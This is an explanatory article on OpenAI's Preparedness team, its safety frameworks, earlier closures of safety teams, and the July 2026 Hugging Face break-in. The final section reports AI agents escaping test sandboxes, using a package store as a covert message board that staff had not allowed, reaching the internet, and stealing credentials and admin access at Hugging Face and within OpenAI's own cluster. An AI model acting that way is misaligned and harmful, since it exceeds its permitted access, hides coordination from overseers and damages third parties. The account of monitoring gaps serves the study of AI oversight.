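# Reactions to the reported disbanding of OpenAI's Preparedness team in August 2026

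## The Preparedness team and its rules, 2023 to early 2026

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team tested whether OpenAI's models could cause or help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and designed safeguards against such risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report on 18 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which follows the Financial Times account, now opens with the denial. News media, safety researchers, former OpenAI staff and public authorities responded to the report and the denial.

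By then the team was almost three years old. It had had three heads, and OpenAI had rewritten its rules once.

### What OpenAI set up in 2023

OpenAI announced the team in late October 2023, as part of its contribution to the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it. OpenAI gave the team several kinds of catastrophic risk to follow:

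- persuasion tailored to the individual
- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model copies itself, finds the resources to keep running and adjusts to its surroundings without human help.

The team also had to write a policy tying test results to decisions about building and releasing models. OpenAI published that policy in December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework. Earlier that month, Mądry told a US Senate forum that the team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023).

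OpenAI ran a public competition to find dangers that its own staff had missed, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. Hundreds of people entered, and roughly 70% of them stressed that models could make malicious people more persuasive, for example in radicalising others online or in political campaigns. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework 16 months later.

The team relied mainly on capability evaluations, which test the most that a model can do in a dangerous field. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so an ordinary user may see far less than a model can do. Testers therefore also work with versions without this training, and with versions they have tuned for the misuse in question.

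OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contains sample evaluations, with placeholders where the scores would go. In one, biologists with doctorates write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, some with only a search engine and others with the model as well. If the model doesn't make the instructions more accurate, complete or innovative, it adds nothing to what textbooks and the web already offer, and the risk counts as Low. A sample evaluation for autonomy tests whether a model can buy server space by itself.

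### The December 2023 framework

OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The first framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI scored each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category.

Each model received two scores per category. The first described the model without safeguards, and determined how well OpenAI had to protect it against theft. The second described the same model with its safeguards in place, and two rules depended on it:

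- OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored High or lower.

A bad rating in one category was enough to trigger the rules. Testing was also meant to continue throughout training, with a new round whenever the effective computing power used to train a model had more than doubled.

The Preparedness team ran the evaluations, kept the scorecard, looked for new kinds of risk and forecast when a model might reach the next level. Every month it sent a report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board of directors. The Safety Advisory Group, a new committee of staff from across the company, weighed the team's evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive or a designee then made the decision, which the board could reverse.

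Neither the team nor the advisory group had a veto. The leadership appointed the group's members and chair in consultation with the board, and OpenAI wrote that the leadership could decide without the group. The team's influence came from its place at the start of the process. It produced the scores that everyone else based their arguments on, the board received its report without having to ask, and it could request an urgent review if a risk developed quickly.

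### The April 2025 revision

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect on 15 April 2025. It covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research). To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or irreparable. The framework defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

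OpenAI moved five other subjects to a list for further research. They include nuclear and radiological threats, autonomous replication, and "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society at large. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

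OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, saying that they had played no part in its actual decisions. A capability now counts as High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and as Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI changed the definitions within the categories too, including those for cybersecurity.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
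|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation | No longer used |
| Medium | Makes skilled attackers much faster at key tasks, for example by halving the time | No longer used |
| High | Without human help, develops demonstration attacks on well-protected targets, or carries out a detailed attack plan | Automates whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
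| Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal |

The change from "all" software to "many" critical systems makes the first Critical test easier to meet, so a model would meet it earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI described its model Astra in terms of "many" systems.

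A model at the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and strong security during development. A model at the Critical threshold needs the safeguards during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for the Critical threshold, and its rule was to halt further development until it had.

The meaning of "sufficiently" is the weak point. Under the first framework, testers were to repeat the same evaluation with the model's safeguards in place, and the model had to score Medium or below. OpenAI now called that method flawed, with some reason, because a model that refuses a test question may still give way to a determined attacker. Under the new framework, OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately and then makes a judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible and welcomed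 its attention to models that act inside the company against their developers' wishes. But it objected that OpenAI gave no level of assurance for the safeguards, and concluded that the text "isn't much of a commitment".

Other commitments became looser:

- In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had tuned for misuse. In 2025 it mentioned such tuning only as an example, for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it plans to publish. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad of the update overall but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments on this point.
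- Independent auditors were to check the 2023 evaluations. Under version 2 OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks that a release warrants them and if they are available.
- OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, say publicly what it is doing, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor.

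### Who tests, advises and decides under version 2

The Safety Advisory Group became more important in 2025. It approves the descriptions of how each risk could come about, decides in doubtful cases whether the framework applies to a model, and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough. Its members serve for one year. The leadership still appoints them but no longer has to consult the board about the appointments.

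Version 2 of the framework also no longer names the Preparedness team, to which OpenAI had assigned a list of duties in 2023. It attributes the evaluations to "our team", without further description, and has the advisory group oversee the framework together with the head of the safety organisation. It includes no replacement for the monthly report to the board.

The chief executive or a designated person still makes the final decision and can act without the advisory group. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group.

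The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership. OpenAI created it in May 2024, and its first members included chief executive Sam Altman and Mądry. Altman had left by September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can demand reports and review the leadership's decisions, which the board can reverse. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. Under version 2, the committee gets most of its information from the leadership whose decisions it reviews.

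### Example: an invented model with a High cyber result

Suppose OpenAI has nearly finished a model called Kestrel and wants to sell access to it. The model and all the figures here are invented, but the steps are those of version 2.

Kestrel is a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) intended for external release, so the framework applies. OpenAI's testers take a version that almost never refuses requests, give it the best available tools and run the automated evaluations. Kestrel solves 71% of a set of network intrusion exercises, above the 60% that the testers decided in advance would suggest it had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity.

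The testers put this in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read the figure, and send the report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group could accept the result at once, or it could decide that Kestrel has not crossed the threshold, because it considers all the evidence and not only the score. One member suspects that some of the exercises were in Kestrel's training data, so the group asks for a "deep dive", in which outside security specialists spend two weeks testing the model on fresh exercises. Kestrel does almost as well, and the group determines that the model has High capability.

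OpenAI must now protect Kestrel's weights to the High security standard. It also needs safeguards against misuse before customers get the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI's employees use it on a large scale.

The staff responsible write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways Kestrel could contribute to a severe cyberattack, match each with a safeguard, and state how well the safeguard works and what risk remains. Their main protection is a filter that blocks 97% of dangerous requests. The advisory group concludes that this is not enough, because attackers can try many times, and recommends that only vetted security professionals get the full capability at first. The staff make the change, and the group recommends release.

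The chief executive receives the recommendation and accepts it, but could have released Kestrel with the original filter against the group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee could then have reviewed the decision, and the board could have reversed it, even after the release. When OpenAI releases Kestrel, it publishes the scope of its testing, the results for each category, its reasons and information about the safeguards, though it may leave out sensitive details.

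A Critical result would have required OpenAI to halt Kestrel's development much earlier, until it had specified safeguards for that level.

Under the 2023 rules, the Preparedness team would have tested Kestrel and included the High score in its monthly report. It would then have consulted other teams on the safeguards and tested the model again. Kestrel could have been released once the new score was down to Medium.

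### Which rules applied in 2026

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was still in force when the Financial Times published its report. OpenAI had added a second document in May 2026, mainly to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the addition.

The new document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a lower bar for severe risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two for cyberattacks closely follow the High and Critical thresholds. Manipulation of the public is back on the list of risks, but OpenAI describes its work on it as exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for how the company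 decides on releases.

On 18 August 2026, the day of the denial, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September, before the update appeared, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version for the threshold's definition.

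The two oversight bodies were still in place when OpenAI described its controls again on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the description, the Safety Advisory Group reviews decisions at each stage of a model's development, with the Safety and Security Committee supervising. The advisory group also settles disagreements among staff about whether to make a safety incident public.

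### Three heads, and a gap

OpenAI removed Mądry as head of Preparedness in July 2024, without a public announcement. The news outlet The Information reported that he had moved to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, and Tejal Patwardhan, one of its earliest members, managed it day to day. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed "our preparedness team" among its safety teams.

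Two months later, Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on an OpenAI team working on health care. He had changed roles three weeks earlier, and his profile now described him as the former head of Preparedness. OpenAI released version 2 of the framework the next day.

An OpenAI spokesperson, asked about Candela's exit, said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework. The spokesperson also said that the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over all safety governance, and that preparedness work was now distributed across several teams working on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

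This is close to the arrangement that the Financial Times reported as news in August 2026. The evidence is thin, but most of it suggests that OpenAI had no separate Preparedness team between April 2025 and February 2026. The spokesperson referred to several teams. Version 2 includes no Preparedness team, although its predecessor relied on one throughout. When OpenAI explained who was in charge after Candela, it pointed to the chair of the advisory group and did not name a new head.

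A smaller group could still have been working under the old name, and the work itself continued. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the company was planning on the assumption that its new models could reach that level, and that it would set up a council of outside security experts. OpenAI later confirmed that it had assessed models before Astra, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at the High threshold for cybersecurity. It did not make clear at the time whether the people running the evaluations formed one team, several teams or parts of teams.

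In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic to run preparedness, according to The Next Web, which cites The Verge. Preparedness again had its own head, ten months after Candela's exit became public. OpenAI may have rebuilt the team, or it may have put one person in charge of work that stayed where it was. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is consistent with both possibilities, since it lists the "Head of Preparedness" among the officials who may propose changes to the document but does not mention the team.

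## OpenAI's earlier closures of safety teams, 2024 to February 2026

Several outlets presented the reported closure of the Preparedness team as the latest in a series. OpenAI had closed three other teams between May 2024 and February 2026:

- Superalignment
- AGI Readiness (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work)
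- Mission Alignment.

Nobody disputes that these three teams are gone. They did very different work, though, and only Superalignment was clearly a team of safety researchers.

### Superalignment, May 2024

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, almost four months before the Preparedness team. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The team had to find a way to do this for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

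In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever explained why the usual methods would fail. OpenAI trained its models partly on human judgments of their answers, and people cannot reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then to run it with a great deal of computing power. The plan had three parts:

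- **Training.** AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge alone. The team would also study how models behave on tasks that nobody supervises.
- **Checking.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings.
- **Stress testing.** The team would train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its checks caught them.

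OpenAI set a four-year deadline, which Leike put at mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). It also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. If the company's computing power had since grown fivefold, the pledge would have come to 4% of the new total.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and on 15 May Leike posted "I resigned" on X without giving a reason. On 17 May Bloomberg and Wired reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

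On 17 May, Leike also gave his reasons for resigning. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. Over the past years, Leike wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Journalists were still quoting the phrase in August 2026.

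He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research was getting harder to do. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on getting ready for the next generations of models, and he listed preparedness as one of the subjects to work on.

Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20%, according to freelance journalist Garrison Lovely's Obsolete Newsletter. This is stronger evidence than the remark about shiny products, because OpenAI had promised a specific figure.

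Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied together on X on 18 May that making a new technology safe for the first time was not easy, and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They also rejected the charge of rushing, writing that OpenAI did not yet know when its coming models would reach its "safety bar for releases" and that it was fine if meeting that bar delayed their release.

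The reply promised rigorous testing, "world-class security" and more safety research, but gave few details. In Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Major controversy erupts at OpenAI* (2024), a blog post that quotes the reply at length, the blogger doubted that such vague words would comfort anyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* also called the statement vague.

#### Where the people and the work went

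OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over the research on risks from more powerful models, Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024) reported, citing Wired. Schulman thought AGI was possible within two or three years, and that OpenAI might want to slow down training and release if AGI came much sooner than expected.

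By late August Schulman had left as well. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) listed him among the departures Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, had described to her. Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He thought people were giving up individually rather than coordinating their exits.

The estimate comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, who had himself left in April, and OpenAI had never published the team's size. But Goldman named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo also told her that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing the "most capable and safest AI systems".

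#### Reactions in 2024

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was unsympathetic to the team. He wrote that people who share a distorted belief in a coming "Great Evil" push one another to extremes until they become toxic to the organisation that employs them and leave. The Decoder considered a milder version of this theory, in which OpenAI had concluded that the danger was exaggerated and had therefore cut the research. It found this hard to reconcile with the choice of Schulman.

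Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* cited critics who thought AI was far from capable of "going rogue", and pointed to its existing effects on misinformation, content ownership and workers' rights. Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li, a professor at Stanford, also thought the AI safety community's fears were overblown, according to Goldman.

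Lawfare, a website on law and national security, gave a more worried account. It linked the two resignations to those of Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, another member of the governance team, and to the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Kokotajlo had said publicly that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

Former staff rarely criticised OpenAI at the time because they risked losing their shares. Just after Leike left, Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, which were often most of their pay. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore little evidence of whether they were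 content.

On 27 May OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the board. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described the committee as a new team with the same charge as the one Altman had dismantled, which is misleading because the committee's job did not include research on how to control a superintelligence.

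### AGI Readiness, October 2024

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI's leaders and studied whether the company and the rest of the world could handle AI that equalled or surpassed human intellect. Miles Brundage, the Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, led the team. He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years.

Brundage's teams also started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its public release, and led the work on the first several "system cards", which describe a model's tests and risks. Until shortly before the closure, AGI Readiness included an economic research sub-team under Pamela Mishkin. Brundage did not say how large the team was.

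He announced its end himself in late October 2024, together with his resignation. Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, gave three reasons for going, and said that he could not easily rank them:

- He had no time for some research that he considered important, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much".
- He wanted to be less biased, and to have others see him as independent. People were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, he wrote.
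- He had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were.

On the question his team was set up to answer, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial, and he distinguished being unready now from being off track to be ready in time. But he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

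He was much more positive about OpenAI than Leike had been. He called it an exciting place to work, recommended working there to most people who had the chance, and called recent additions to the board steps in the right direction. He also said OpenAI had offered to support his new work. In his farewell message, he warned colleagues against groupthink and told them they had an obligation to speak up, adding that doing so usually has milder consequences than people expect.

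The economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Brundage wrote that the rest of the team would join other teams, and that he was helping Joshua Achiam move some projects to the Mission Alignment team Achiam was building. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify how the company would redeploy the other staff. At least one policy researcher who had worked with Brundage soon left OpenAI too, citing his departure and the end of the team.

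OpenAI gave no reasons for closing the team, according to heise online's *OpenAI dissolves AGI consulting team*.

A CNBC report on the closure of AGI Readiness, which NBC DFW published as *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, noted that Superalignment had ended five months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* described AGI Readiness as a group that developed safeguards for advanced AI, and presented Brundage's words as serious concern about its closure. His own post does not support this account: he described a team that did policy research and gave advice, reported the closure without comment, and applied his remark about readiness to every frontier lab.

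Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge who had often worked with Brundage, called his departure the "end of an era". In The Obsolete Newsletter, Lovely took it as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead. He wondered whether the timing was related to reports that the company planned to restructure as a for-profit corporation. He also quoted an X user who reasoned that Brundage would surely have more advice to give, so if he had finished advising OpenAI's executives, they were probably not listening.

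Lovely suggested that Brundage might have kept quiet about such a grievance to avoid deterring other safety-minded people from working at OpenAI. Harsh criticism can put pressure on a company, but driving those people away would be a loss if the culture could still improve. This explanation is possible but speculative, and Lovely acknowledged that Brundage might have few complaints.

Brundage did confirm that OpenAI limited what its researchers could publish, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write the company's. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. Fortune noted that Altman had once criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

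### Mission Alignment, February 2026

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Achiam, on 25 September 2024. The same day, chief technology officer Mira Murati and two senior researchers announced that they were leaving.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* was the first to report, in February 2026, that OpenAI had closed the team in the preceding weeks and transferred its seven employees to other teams. Achiam was to become "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the closure to the news site TechCrunch. A spokesperson described it as a routine reorganisation and said the members were doing similar work in their new positions.

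#### What did the team do?

Accounts differ on whether Mission Alignment did alignment research. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, TechCrunch's report of 11 February, Ropek (2026) used OpenAI's own words about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like Superalignment's work. But in another version of the article's opening, quoted by Ftrain, the team's purpose was to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees.

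Most other accounts are closer to that second version. Platformer wrote that OpenAI had created the team to promote its stated mission. dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* said the team helped employees and the public understand the mission and the impact of AI. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* gave a similar description, but said the job was not superficial because the team also had to ensure that OpenAI's internal operations matched the mission.

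The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (July 2026) called Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but the record gives little support for this. Superalignment's research went to Schulman in May 2024, four months before Mission Alignment existed, whereas Brundage is on record as moving projects from AGI Readiness to Achiam. Mission Alignment, with seven people, could hardly have continued a programme to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power.

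Mission Alignment most likely explained the mission, checked the company's conduct against it and took on some policy work from Brundage's team. The confusion probably comes partly from the name, because "alignment" has a technical meaning in AI research and an everyday one in offices.

Achiam stayed at OpenAI after the closure. In a blog post, he wrote that as chief futurist he would support the mission by studying how the world would change in response to AI. He left five months later, after almost nine years at the company. He told staff that no single incident had caused his decision and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the major labs, according to a summary of Wired's report in AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

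### The three closures and the August 2026 case

OpenAI's response is the clearest difference between August 2026 and the earlier cases.

| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | October 2024 | Reported in February 2026 | End of July 2026, according to the Financial Times |
| Main task | Research on controlling superintelligence | Advice on readiness for AGI | Promoting the company's mission; accounts differ | Testing models for catastrophic risks |
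| Announced or leaked | Reported by the press | Announced by its leader | Reported by the press | Reported by the press |
| Confirmed or denied | Confirmed | Not contested; no reasons given | Confirmed as routine | Denied |
| Leader | Both leaders left | Left | Stayed, then left in July 2026 | Stayed, with a new subject |
| Work | Moved to other research groups | Moved to several teams, including Mission Alignment | Moved to other teams | Split by subject among existing teams |

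Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, now works on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

The earlier closures make OpenAI's denial harder to dismiss in one respect. The company acknowledged that Superalignment was gone in 2024 and that Mission Alignment was gone in 2026, and both times it said the team's work continued elsewhere. If it saw the Preparedness case the same way, it had no obvious reason to deny the closure, although the reported closure came at a far more awkward time.

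Whether the Preparedness team was "disbanded" depends partly on what the word means. In August 2026, OpenAI described an arrangement with separate leaders for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks. This resembles what it had earlier called redistributing a team's work, but this time OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI did not say in any of the four cases that it was ending the work, and outsiders have had little way to check how much of it continued after a move. The new leader of Superalignment's research left within about three months. Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to a team that OpenAI closed 16 months after creating it, and it is unclear what happened to them after that. A formal transfer is therefore weak evidence that a project kept its staff, computing power or influence.

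The four teams also had different roles in the company. Superalignment worked on systems that did not yet exist, and AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment had no fixed part in the rules for releasing a model. The Preparedness team did, at least under the 2023 framework. Closing it would more directly affect which models reach the public if it still had that role in 2026, but version 2 of the framework leaves that open.

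### Third team, or fourth?

The most common count was three safety teams disbanded in two years. It appears in the title of Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), on the website of a small IT company, and in English, German and Spanish headlines from Gagadget, a technology site. Some Chinese coverage counted four teams.

In August, The Next Web listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness as disbanded safety teams. It left out a fourth, Mission Alignment, although its own July article had included that team in what it called a pattern of disbandments.

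The total depends on two choices, whether to count Mission Alignment as a safety team and whether to accept OpenAI's denial:

| | If OpenAI disbanded Preparedness | If OpenAI's denial is right |
|---|---|---|
| Counting Mission Alignment | 4 | 3 |
| Leaving out Mission Alignment | 3 | 2 |

If the denial is accurate, the count of three closed safety teams can still be right, but only if the third is Mission Alignment rather than Preparedness. The headlines would still be wrong about the event they were reporting, because OpenAI would have closed no safety team in July 2026.

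"In two years" is also approximate, since about 26 months passed between the end of Superalignment in May 2024 and the end of July 2026. A strict two-year limit would exclude Superalignment, the best-known case, and the count would reach three only if Mission Alignment were included. If OpenAI's denial is correct, the three closures from Superalignment to Mission Alignment happened within 21 months.

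An earlier reorganization also complicates every version of the count. By April 2025, OpenAI had already spread the preparedness work across several teams, apparently without keeping a separate Preparedness team. If a list of closures counts this kind of redistribution as a disbanding in July 2026, it should do the same for 2025. The Preparedness team would then appear twice or, if OpenAI never rebuilt it after hiring Scandinaro, only once, more than a year earlier than the headlines reported.

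## July and early August 2026: the Hugging Face attack, the departures and the Astra pause

In the six weeks before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, several senior people left, and OpenAI paused some of the work on its next model, Astra. All of this was already public when the report came out.

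### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Hugging Face's cofounder, Clement Delangue, suspected a leading AI company. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks.

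OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. It left out some of the safeguards used in its public models to measure the models' full capabilities.

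GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, took part in the attack, but a second model did most of the damage. OpenAI first described the second model as a "pre-release model", but said on 28 July that it was a research prototype the company had never planned to release.

#### How far the agents got

The weak point was Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents could install. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes there for other agents, although OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate. They also found a way to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet for them.

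OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the steps that led to Hugging Face:

- **8 July:** Agents in the ExploitGym tests reached the internet through Artifactory and set up a new message board.
- **10 July:** An agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- **11 July:** Agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time.
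- **12 July:** Agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers. Getting there from the first machine took them less than 13 hours.
- **13 July:** Agents entered Hugging Face's private source code and submitted a change, which never took effect.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products.

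The agents also attacked OpenAI's research network. On 19 July, agents running a third model gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. This model came from the same family as Astra, but OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages.

#### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

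On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found the next day that the agents had gained administrator rights. The responders took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board's significance. Other staff had known about the board for weeks, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

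OpenAI also failed to notice the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own network led staff to stop the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken them.

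OpenAI staff described much of this on 5 August at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought companies were moving too fast to do things well. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, said AI companies "don't monitor what's happening" in their tests.

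Korman's criticism fits OpenAI's account. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The attack mattered for the August report because it grew out of a capability evaluation. OpenAI had set up the Preparedness team to run tests of this kind, but did not say in its 26 August account which team was in charge of this one.

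#### What METR found

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents had behaved. The two groups published their findings on 26 August, so the first readers of the Financial Times report did not have them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

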